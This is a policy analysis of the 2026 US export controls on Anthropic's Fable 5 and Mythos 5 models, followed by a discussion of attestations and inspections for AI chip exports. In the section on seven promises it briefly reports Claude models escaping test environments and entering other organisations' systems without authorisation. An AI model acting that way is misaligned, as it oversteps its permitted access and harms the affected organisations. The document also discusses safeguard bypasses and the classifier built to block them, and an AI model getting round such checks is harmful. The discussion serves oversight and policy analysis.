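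The two accounts are partly about different things. Anthropic was defending its model and the official was criticising the company's behaviour, so the flaw could have been minor and Anthropic's response to it still poor. Anthropic later named the rival models on which it had reproduced the results. The department published no technical evidence with its order. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick asking for the evaluations behind the order, the names of the evaluators and the criteria for lifting the control. They also asked whether he had held other models to the same standard (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

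### Why everyone lost access

The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic switched both models off for all customers because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Under the EAR, a "foreign person" is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, plus any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The definition covers a French engineer working in Chicago but not an American working in Paris.

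An internet address gives a user's rough location, and a payment card usually gives the country of the bank. Neither reveals citizenship or residence status, so Anthropic would have needed identity documents from its users and from people who reached the models through other companies' products. It would also have had to block its own foreign employees from using the models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for assessing users' nationality.

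Such controls would themselves depend on statements from users and customers. A user can tick a box marked "US citizen", and a corporate customer can promise to admit only American staff, but somebody would have to check the documents. Even a careful check at registration would not stop someone from later using a borrowed account.

### How the department lifted the controls

On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex to a second letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, so nobody had to check nationalities. Anthropic only had to restrict access to the listed organisations, which it could do account by account.

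Semafor reports that the government had also thought some partners with access to Mythos were too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained under export control.

Four days later the department lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned to users around the world on 1 July. Anthropic announced no nationality check, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* said it was unclear what the company had changed to prevent access by foreign nationals. The changes Anthropic described concern what the model will do for any user. The control had been based on who the users were, but the settlement that ended it covered the behaviour of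 the model and the company.

The two later letters removed the need for a licence rather than granting one, for listed organisations on 26 June and for everyone on 30 June. Unlike breaking a licence condition, breaking one of Anthropic's promises therefore does not in itself violate the EAR.

### Seven promises and how anyone could see them broken

In the letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw, Lutnick cited three commitments by Anthropic as the grounds for lifting the restrictions, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic published its own list of four commitments the same day. The two lists overlap, but Anthropic's is more detailed.

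| Promise | What would break it | Who could observe a breach |
|---|---|---|
| **In Lutnick's letter** | | |
| Detect and address security risks | Not looking for risks, or leaving a serious known one open | Anthropic; outside testers can find some open flaws |
| Work with the government on protocols and releases | Refusing to take part | The officials involved |
| Report malicious activity | Finding an attack and keeping quiet | Anthropic, unless the government hears of the attack elsewhere |
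| **In Anthropic's post** | | |
| Give the government early access to major new models and their safeguards | Releasing such a model without that access | The officials who should have had access |
| Notify the government of significant bypasses and misuse, and share the new safeguards built in response | Withholding a significant case or the new safeguard | Anthropic; sometimes the researcher who reported the bypass |
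| Provide staff and computing power for joint research | Not providing them, though Anthropic named no amounts | The officials involved |
| Work towards a voluntary industry standard | Little short of walking away, since there is no deadline | Officials and other AI companies |

A successful bypass does not by itself break the promise to address risks, because Anthropic had already warned that perfect resistance is probably impossible for any developer. A breach would be in how the company searched for problems or how fast it fixed them, and outsiders see little of either. A researcher can establish that a flaw is still open but not how long Anthropic has known about it. Anthropic did open a reporting programme for Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform where researchers submit security flaws, so those who use it will at least know when they reported a flaw.

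Cooperation is easier to observe because officials take part in it, but "working with" the government is vague. A company could attend every meeting, reject every proposal and still claim to have kept its word. The promise of early access is more definite, since it applies to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. But Anthropic did not specify who decides whether a model qualifies or how many days of access officials will get.

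The promise to report malicious activity is the hardest to check. If Anthropic reports nothing in a month, officials cannot tell whether nothing happened, its monitoring missed something or it held something back. In June the government heard about the bypass through Amazon, so a third party can sometimes supply the missing information. An auditor could look for omissions more regularly by comparing Anthropic's reports with the company's records of what users did. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be retained for 30 days, partly to investigate bypasses, so the auditor might have to work quickly.

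Anthropic's own version covers only "significant" bypasses and misuse patterns, and the June dispute was largely about whether one bypass was significant. The company is drafting a scoring method with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate a bypass on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack
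- how easily others could find it

Officials could use an agreed score to define a breach in advance, such as failing to report any bypass above a certain level within a day. Anthropic has not proposed such a deadline, but it has promised to begin countermeasures immediately after confirming a bypass of the most severe class.

Some later incidents don't fit any of the wording well. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. These were clearly security risks, but "malicious activity" usually implies that a person meant harm.

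### What a breach would lead to

Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments. A new licence requirement could again take effect within hours, and fines or prosecution could follow if Anthropic then gave foreigners access without a licence. As Reuters described it, the letter sets no fine for breaking the commitments. The general federal law on false statements covers lying to the department, but generally not a promise that a company meant to keep and later broke.

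The threat is serious because Anthropic would lose customers and revenue if two of its leading models were unavailable for even a few weeks. For the same reason, the government may be reluctant to carry it out over a late report or a missed meeting. The June order also cut off American businesses and allied governments, and some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch". The threat is therefore more credible as a response to an open refusal to cooperate than to small lapses.

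Lutnick also reserved the right to bring the controls back "if circumstances change". Anthropic could therefore keep every promise and still lose access to foreign customers, so it has less to gain from keeping its promises.

### What CAISI tested

One part of the settlement, Fable 5's safeguards, did get an outside test, by the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors a conversation and blocks dangerous requests. By Anthropic's measurements, it stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

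Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the earlier and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". It gives no figures from CAISI and does not explain how the centre ran its tests. CAISI is independent of Anthropic, but it is part of the department that imposed the controls and was negotiating their removal.

Its reported praise for the earlier safeguards is awkward for the department, which had found an unacceptable risk while those safeguards were in place. Officials may have wanted a higher standard than "extraordinarily strong", or cared more about Anthropic's conduct than about the technical finding. They have not published a threshold that would settle the question.

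A test also covers only the version tested. Anthropic plans to keep adjusting the classifier so that it blocks fewer harmless requests, and each adjustment could let some harmful ones through. The company promised to share safeguards it builds in response to a bypass or misuse, but that wording doesn't clearly cover a later decision to relax a safeguard.

### Outside assessors and voluntary frameworks since June

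In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. METR's staff are better placed than any previous outsider to notice if Anthropic neglects a security risk, so they may be able to check part of the first promise in Lutnick's letter. To check the promise to report malicious activity, they would also have to compare user records with what the government had received. Lutnick still decides whether Anthropic has honoured its commitments to the Commerce Department.

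OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that the company would admit METR and three other organisations, each within an agreed scope. These organisations examine OpenAI, so their work has no bearing on Anthropic's promises. In June, OpenAI had limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to government-approved partners. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that it did so at the White House's request. OpenAI complied but objected to such a process becoming the long-term default.

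On 29 September the heads of several AI companies, including Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of it. Such an auditor could examine how well Anthropic detects security risks. But Business Today's *Trump's AI push* reports that each company picks its own evaluator and decides whether to publish the findings, and that the accord specifies no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord sets no common testing method.

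The government has a framework for testing models before release, but it is voluntary too. An executive order of 2 June invited developers to give officials access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The White House finalised the details in August but had not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders cannot tell what participating developers have agreed to do.

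No later licence requirement for a named AI model is publicly known. Since is-informed letters are confidential, there could be others.

### Is using a model an export?

The threat to reimpose the controls depends on whether the department had the power to impose them. Lutnick cited two provisions, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains on Mondaq. The Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows an is-informed letter when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for using these provisions to require a licence for every foreigner, whatever the country or use.

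Both provisions require an export or another transfer to control. Sending an item out of the country is an export. So is a "deemed export", in which someone inside the United States releases technology or source code to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that a conversation with Fable 5 counts as a release. The user sees only the model's answers, not its weights, design or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it also treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026.

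The department could respond by pointing to distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek copy its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can recreate part of a model, giving someone access to the model starts to look like slowly transferring it.

The Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of work, yet the EAR exempts object code from the rule on deemed exports. The comparison is less useful when the users are abroad, because sending object code abroad is still an export. Even then, the exporter sends the program itself, which Anthropic does not do.

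Another possibility, raised by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that a single answer might be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. This avoids the problem of release, since the user receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the two models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to develop.

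The Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had supported but Congress has not passed, suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked power over remote access. The November 2026 rule on data centres applies to the hardware and who uses it, so it does not establish that using a model is an export.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, took the issue to a federal court in Washington on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the judge to vacate the order, arguing that the department had exceeded its statutory authority. The department lifted the controls a week later, which removed the immediate harm to Legion. No court is publicly known to have ruled on whether access is an export.

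Anthropic won a different case against the government in August. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. That dispute was about military use of Anthropic's models, and the ruling does not affect the department's export powers.

### The control on model weights

Export law fits a model's weights much better than it fits access to the model. The weights are a file, so sending them abroad is a transfer in the ordinary sense. Anyone who has the weights and the model's design can run the model without the developer.

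In January 2025 BIS added an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091, to its control list. The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS gave up enforcing two days before companies had to comply. The entry was still in the regulations during the June 2026 dispute, but it could not be used to restrict ordinary Fable 5 users, because they never received the weights.

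Holland & Knight report that the November 2026 rule removed the entry and a provision that had extended the control to certain weights produced abroad. Published weights had never needed a licence under the entry, and Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer cannot recall them. To stop a company from sending unpublished weights abroad, BIS would now have to use its rules on particular users and uses, write a new rule or send another is-informed letter.

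## The case for relying on statements backed by penalties

Most of the export conditions on AI chips and models rest on statements that no outsider has to check. Some people consider this a reasonable way to run export controls, as long as the penalties for lying are heavy enough. Companies would do the routine checking, while BIS would investigate suspicious cases and the government would concentrate on punishing companies that lied. Chip makers, officials and export lawyers have each defended parts of this approach, usually when arguing about a particular rule.

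### What a signature adds

Statements take less time than inspections. BIS estimated that the extra paperwork for an application under its January 2026 rule takes about 17 minutes, while a visit to a data centre abroad can take days.

Statements backed by penalties can also let lawful trade move quickly. BIS can take 90 days to process a licence application, and the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) found that its processing slowed on average between the start of 2025 and June 2026, partly because of staff turnover and a government shutdown. A sale that needs only a truthful statement avoids this wait. Nvidia objected to excessive bureaucracy when BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). For sales that do need a licence, Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across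 AI Ecosystem* (2026) presents the January policy as a way to judge the risk of each transaction without sweeping bans that would also stop low-risk sales. BIS needs information to make those judgements, and the exporter can supply it most easily.

A signed statement also records what a company said, when it said it and which officer signed. If licensed chips turn up at the wrong company in Shenzhen, investigators can compare the statement with the facts instead of having to reconstruct what the seller knew from emails and invoices. They can also charge the signer with lying, even if they never find out who moved the chips.

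The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, asked BIS to accept more attestations under the foundry due-diligence rule. One request concerned multi-project wafers, on which a factory makes prototypes for several customers at once. Each design yields only a few hundred chips per batch, and their transistor counts are fixed before they leave the factory. The association asked BIS to exempt these wafers or else accept the factory's attestation that a chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. This is a good case for relying on a statement, because the factory knows the transistor count first-hand and would gain little by lying about so few chips.

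The association also wanted approved American packaging companies to be allowed to attest for their plants abroad, including plants in D:5 countries. It argued that the parent company is responsible for the plant's checks anyway, and that foreign competitors would take the work if the plant could not do it. Under the proposal, the company signing the attestation would have assets that BIS can reach, although its managers in the United States may know less about a shipment than the plant's manager does.

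Penalties cannot give a signer information they lack. If BIS had not vetted a chip's designer, its rule required the factory to get an attestation about the finished chip from the packager before sending the packager the wafer. The association pointed out that a packager cannot accurately describe a chip it has not yet received, let alone packaged.

ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* warns exporters of the "certification risk" in the January rule and expects licences to go to those "with the courage and wherewithal to apply". An exporter that doubts its Chinese buyer may not sign the certification, in which case the threat of a penalty stops a doubtful sale before any official has reviewed it. The threat could also deter a careful exporter with a legitimate customer but fail to deter a reckless one.

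### When lying pays

A simple calculation shows how large a penalty has to be. Suppose a false statement gains a company an amount G. If the authorities catch the company, it loses that gain and also pays F, which includes fines and any other losses. They catch it with probability p. On average, lying then earns the company:

(1 − p) × G − p × F

This is above zero, and lying pays, when:

p < G / (G + F)

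An exporter that could gain $3 million from a false statement about a $10 million order faces a maximum civil penalty of twice the value of the transaction, or $20 million. Lying pays if the chance of getting caught is below 3/23, or 13%. A foreign broker with the same $3 million to gain might have only $1 million that US authorities could take. For the broker, lying pays if the chance is below 3/4, or 75%. If the chance is between 13% and 75%, the same false statement pays for the broker but not for the exporter.

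The calculation leaves out several things. It treats a company as indifferent to risk, but an officer who could go to prison may be much more cautious. It also uses the maximum penalty, though BIS often settles for less. And people are deterred by how likely they think they are to get caught, which may differ from the real likelihood.

The authorities catch a liar only if somebody notices the diversion and investigators then prove that the signer lied. A signed statement raises p by making the lie easier to prove, but it does much less to help anyone notice the diversion. Suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody notices. If vague paperwork gives investigators a 40% chance of proving the lie, p is 8% and lying is worth the risk. If a specific signed statement raises the chance of proof to 90%, p is 18% and lying is no longer worth the risk. But if somebody notices only one diversion in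 ten, p cannot exceed 10%, and lying is worth the risk even when proof is certain.

BIS has recently concentrated on F, the penalty. Its *Annual Report to Congress* gives total penalties of about $324 million for 2025, an 18-fold increase. Torres Trade Law quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, as saying that too many businesses had seen export controls as "a cost of doing business". Enforcement also brings in more than it costs. BIS's enforcement arm had a budget of $87 million in fiscal year 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*, and the agency collected roughly $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. These totals don't measure what share of liars BIS catches, and a single case can change them a great deal. In February 2026, Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, settled for $252 million.

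David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, testified to Congress that the penalties are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors" (US Department of Commerce, 2026). *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China's military push* reports that he suggested they could start at four times the value of the transaction. For the exporter in the example, that would raise the maximum penalty to $40 million and lower the threshold from 13% to 7%. The broker's threshold would stay at 75%, because the broker can lose only $1 million however large the fine is.

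### Whether signing makes people more honest

Signing a statement might also make people feel more obliged to tell the truth. If they lie less as a result, attestations would have some value even where the authorities rarely catch anyone who lies.

In 2012 Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people were more honest if they signed a form before filling it in instead of after. They ran two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, in which people could overstate their earnings on a test. They also reported a field experiment in which 13,488 customers of a car insurer gave the mileage on their cars. Customers who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 miles more than those who signed at the bottom, which looked like greater honesty because low mileage usually means a cheaper policy. Governments in several countries began to move the signature on their forms.

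*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea in six studies with 5,794 participants and found no effect in any of them. All five original authors took part in the last study, which repeated the first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people. In 2021 the research-methods blog Data Colada published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data. In the data, customers were as likely to have driven 500 miles as 40,000, nobody had driven more than 50,000, and the new readings lacked the round numbers that people tend to write down. The journal retracted the paper that September (*Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*, 2021).

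The 2012 paper was about where people sign, but for export forms it matters more whether they sign at all. One experiment in that paper and one in the later paper included a group that signed nothing, and neither found a difference between that group and people who signed at the bottom. Kristal and colleagues considered this too little evidence for a conclusion.

A much larger experiment compared making a promise with making none. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024), in *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, recruited 21,506 people in Britain and the United States for a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then reported their earnings, which the researchers taxed at 35% to benefit the Red Cross. One group made no promise. Each of the other groups agreed to one of 21 honesty oaths, by ticking a box or typing out the text. Each group had roughly 1,000 people.

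People who made no promise declared 82.3% of their income on average, and people who took an oath declared 86.2%. The difference of 3.9 percentage points, or 0.09 standard deviations, was below the 0.15 standard deviations that the researchers had set as the smallest meaningful effect. Ten of the 21 oaths produced a statistically significant improvement. The most effective oath raised declared income by 8.5 points, or 0.20 standard deviations, and reduced the share who lied from 31.3% to 18.5%.

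The most effective oath named exactly what participants had to be honest about, which was their final income from the sorting task. Appeals to trust or good character did little. This gives some support to certifications that name specific facts, like those in the January rule, over a general declaration that everything is true. But the evidence is weak. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the more elaborate oaths did significantly better than a plain promise to provide honest information, which did not do significantly better than no promise. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, which reports another set of experiments, also found a small overall effect of 0.13 standard deviations, and in one of its studies the oath made people less honest.

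The game differs from an export sale in ways that limit its relevance. As Young (2025) notes in *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?*, participants could lie without risk, so the experiment measured the effect of a promise with no penalty attached. The tax due was about 24 pence per person. Someone who hesitates to lie for pennies may find it easier for $3 million, especially if colleagues have prepared the form. But an export official who signs a false certification risks prosecution. The experiments give no reason to expect much from the act of signing, so the case for statements has to rest on their legal consequences.

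### Shell companies and signers abroad

The broker in the example has $1 million to lose, but a shell company, which has no real business, may have almost nothing. If it stands to gain $3 million and has $50,000 in the bank, lying pays unless the chance of getting caught is above 98%. Its owners can close it after one shipment and register another. The office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A network of that size can easily afford to register a new company for every order.

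People who favour statements reply that someone within reach of US law usually signs too. The *Issue Brief* from IAPS, an AI policy research institute, notes that the major server builders and distributors typically have their headquarters in the United States, and that many foreign companies have assets or business there or depend on its financial system. If BIS holds the American seller responsible for checking its buyer, the seller has a reason to turn shell companies away. This works only if BIS can show that the seller should have recognised the buyer as a shell.

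Washington can also punish foreign companies by cutting off their supply. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that, under the November 2026 rule, foreigners involved in evasion could face temporary export prohibitions or be added to the Entity List. The list names foreign parties that need a licence for specified US goods. The Commerce Department will also consider import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

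The threat of losing future licences can matter more than any fine to a company that expects to keep buying American chips. If the broker would also lose $5 million in future profits, the chance of getting caught needed to deter it falls from 75% to 33%. For a data-centre operator that expected $100 million in future profits from US chips, lying to gain $3 million would not be worth the risk unless the chance of getting caught was below 3%. But the threat has little effect on a shell company, which expects no future business under that name, and it might also have less effect on the operator if the operator could no longer get a licence anyway.

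### Sellers who would rather not ask

An American seller has a reason to avoid asking a buyer awkward questions, even though US authorities can easily take action against it. An honest answer might lose the seller the sale, and might also give it what the law counts as knowledge that the chips were going to the wrong place. BIS forbids this kind of deliberate ignorance, but according to Lawfare, the agency reportedly hesitates to fine a company without evidence that it actually knew about the violation. If that is right, ignorance protects sellers better in practice than the regulations suggest.

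Sellers are more tempted to ignore diversion when the customer is large. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. The allegations do not establish that Nvidia ignored diversion. But its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said by mid-2025 that there was "no evidence" of AI chip diversion, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. Peters said yes when a member of Congress asked him in 2026 whether chips were being smuggled.

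A rule can deal with part of this problem by requiring the seller to ask, as both 2026 rules do. Under the November presumption that Katten describes, a data centre's refusal to answer now counts against it, so the seller gains less by keeping quiet. But the seller still has little reason to test an answer that looks plausible, since a good file of documents is also its best defence.

BIS could change that by fining sellers for careless checks as well as for deliberate violations. It has already imposed a large penalty on the German technology company Bosch for violations that were not wilful.

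### Companies that report themselves

Bosch itself told the US authorities about potential violations at two subsidiaries outside the United States, and BIS alleged 109 violations. BIS halved the penalty to $36 million in return for Bosch's disclosure and cooperation, according to Holland & Knight (2026). On 17 June 2026 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First Declination* (2026) describes this as the National Security Division's first such decision under the self-disclosure policy that the department had revised in March.

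Voluntary disclosure is a major part of the case for relying on statements, because companies can find and report problems in their own records that BIS would never see, such as a customer's lie. But a 50% discount on the penalty is not enough to make disclosure worthwhile. Suppose the exporter in the earlier example considers confessing after it has made its $3 million. It would give up the $3 million and pay half of the $20 million penalty, for a total cost of $13 million. If it stays silent and is caught, it loses $23 million. On these figures, confessing costs less on average only if the chance of getting caught is above 13/23, or 57%.

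Other incentives have to make up the difference. The Justice Department can spare the company a criminal case, which may matter more to its executives than the fine. According to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, BIS also treats deliberately not disclosing a significant violation as grounds for a higher penalty. In the year after BIS introduced some of these changes, disclosures of more serious violations rose 30% and industry tips about other companies rose 20%, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). This suggests that companies respond to such incentives, although violations could also have become more common.

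Companies will stop disclosing violations if they think it gains them too little. Mondaq (2026) reports that the engineering company Exyte disclosed its violations and still paid $1.5 million, where the maximum penalty was over $5 million. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke warns that companies may deal with violations internally if the government becomes more aggressive towards those that come forward. Peters had the same concern about raising penalties. In any case, a broker who planned a diversion from the start is unlikely to report it, so disclosure mostly reveals mistakes and lies that honest companies find in their own supply chains.

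### Rewards for insiders

An employee may know about a diversion that the company wants to hide. The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would pay such employees to report it. The US Senate passed the bill in May 2026, and it then needed a vote in the House of Representatives.

The bill would give whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the fines collected when their original information led to successful enforcement. BIS would have to open a secure reporting platform within 120 days of the bill becoming law and start a formal investigation of any credible report within 60 days. The bill would also forbid employers from dismissing or harassing people who lawfully reported violations. Export-control fines would finance the fund for the rewards, according to the office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), who is one of the bill's sponsors.

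Whistleblowers already have some options, including a Justice Department pilot programme for corporate whistleblowers listed in National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*. A Treasury programme rewards tips about sanctions, but Whistleblower.law, which supports the bill, argues that the programme does not clearly cover violations of the EAR.

A reward raises the chance that somebody reports a diversion, which a higher fine does not. If the exporter in the example paid its full $20 million penalty, the informant would receive between $2 million and $6 million. That might persuade a sales clerk to report the diversion, and a manager planning to lie would have to worry about everyone who could see the paperwork. The reward could bring the chance of detection above 13% without any additional inspectors.

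Critics worry that rewards will attract false or exaggerated tips, lead employees to bypass their company's own compliance staff, and leave BIS with more reports than it can handle. The last concern is serious because BIS would have only 60 days to act on each credible report. Rewards would also be smallest where BIS most needs information. Because the bill ties them to the fines collected, someone who reported the foreign broker could receive at most $300,000, and someone who reported an empty shell company might receive nothing.

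## The case for inspections and independent auditors

A penalty deters lying only if someone is likely to notice the lie. Supporters of inspections therefore want someone other than the signer to examine the chips, the building or the computing records. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024), a blog article on export audits, points out that an end-use certificate is a buyer's statement about itself, and a buyer who intends to divert goods will not admit it.

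BIS already does some inspections. Two proposals from 2026, both co-written by Erich Grunewald of IAPS, would add private auditors, because BIS has too few officers to visit most of the places AI chips go.

### How BIS checks an export

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes how BIS conducts its visits, which it calls end-use checks. A BIS specialist searches shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky exports and proposes a check. If a supervisor approves, BIS notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and arranges the visit through the US embassy. An export control officer, a BIS employee posted abroad, usually makes the visit. In countries outside the officers' areas, agents fly in from the United States.

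At the Malaysian data centre, the officer would look for the servers, see whether their use matched the licence and collect evidence such as photographs and invoices. The officer then recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor in the United States makes the final decision:

- **Favourable:** the buyer is complying with the licence and the regulations.
- **Unfavourable:** there are signs of a violation, such as goods in the wrong place.
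- **Unverified:** the officer could not complete the check, for example because the company refused entry or had no office at its address.

After an unfavourable rating, the specialist should open a preliminary investigation and put the company on an internal watch list, so that later licence applications that name it get extra scrutiny. A company with an unverified rating also goes on the watch list, and BIS may add it to the public Unverified List.

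The inspector general found weaknesses at almost every step of checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Most specialists did not say they used BIS's guidelines for choosing shipments to check, and one had never heard of them. One specialist searched the past 12 months of transactions, while another went back five years. Of 157 checks the auditors reviewed, 111 had no supporting records in BIS's case system. BIS opened no investigation after 7 of the 38 unfavourable ratings, and it left 15 of the 94 companies with unverified ratings off the watch list.

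Checks in China have similar problems. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), BIS approved 642 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong over five years, compared with 9.3 million exports, and never carried out 23 of the checks.

### How many checks BIS can make

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, but only 54 of them took place before it had decided on a licence. It processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, so for nearly every application it had to judge the buyer without visiting it.

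Officers posted abroad made about 88% of the checks. There were 12 of these officers in June 2025, or roughly one for every 135 checks, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Dozens of countries had no officer assigned to them, according to proposed findings published by the House Rules Committee (2026). By July 2026 the number of enforcement officials abroad had risen to 25. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, BIS's head, Kessler (2026), told Congress that he wanted 65 and that enforcement resources were "spread too thin". If each of the 65 made 135 checks a year, BIS could complete nearly 8,800 annually.

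The extra officers depend on funding from Congress. BIS has asked for $450 million for fiscal year 2027, almost double the $235 million it received for 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*. A bill would give BIS $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Kessler's plan would raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its staff from 299 positions to 669.

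Nobody has established how many checks would be enough. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and worked out its staffing needs one budget at a time. The inspector general recommended that BIS assess how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, arguing that a fixed number would tempt officers to rush. It also objected to the auditors' comparison of its checks with all US exports, because most exports are goods such as farm products that BIS does not control or has no reason to inspect. That objection is fair, but it does not show what percentage of the relevant exports BIS checks.

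BIS's 2025 report does not give the number of checks with bad results. The inspector general reports that, of the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, officers rated 544 favourable, 38 (6%) unfavourable and 94 (14%) unverified. BIS considers the 20% rated unfavourable or unverified to be evidence that its checks work. But it chose the shipments to check because they looked risky, so the figure does not measure the share of all exports that is diverted. The State Department runs similar checks on arms exports. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements* reports that just under a third of the cases the department closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavourable.

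### Checking where the chips are

Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods of verification that could be ready for chip exports within about a year. They prefer methods that private companies can carry out, because they doubt that even $450 million would give BIS enough resources. The table covers all their proposals except one that uses signals from the chips themselves.

| Method | Who would do it | Cost or burden | Authors' rating |
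|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | BIS, the exporter or an auditor | AI could do much of the reading | Low |
| Site visits | BIS or an auditor | Labour-intensive, and the inspector needs access to the building | High |
| Fixed video cameras | BIS or an auditor | Less than a visit, after installation | Medium |
| Video tours directed by an auditor | BIS or an auditor | Less than a visit, but site staff must take part | Medium |
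| Random return of chips | BIS or an auditor chooses the chips; US diplomatic posts receive them | No inspector travels, but the posts need storage and trained staff | High |
| Stricter KYC checks | The exporter or an auditor | Extra research on high-risk buyers | Medium |
| Audits of KYC checks | An auditor, with BIS reviewing the results | Review of the exporter's files | Medium |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | An auditor | Local expertise | Low |
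| Audits of cloud computing power | The provider compiles records for BIS or an auditor | Access to billing and usage records | Medium |

A high rating means a method is hard to evade even for a well-funded group linked to a state. A sophisticated evader could get around a method rated medium, and a moderately funded evader acting alone could defeat one rated low. The authors based the ratings on their judgement, not on tests. They also judged costs without a formal model and gave no dollar figure for any method in the table.

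An auditor tracing documents would pick chips at random and follow their paperwork from the manufacturer to the data centre. The parties and quantities on the licence should match the invoice, the air waybill and the warehouse receipts. Because chips are hard to trace through foreign resellers, Avellar and Grunewald would use this method mainly to check that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to prohibited customers.

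A site visit tests whether the paperwork is accurate. Before the visit, the operator would send the inspector a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who would be present. The inspector would count the chips, read a random sample of serial numbers and photograph the equipment, recording the time and place of each picture.

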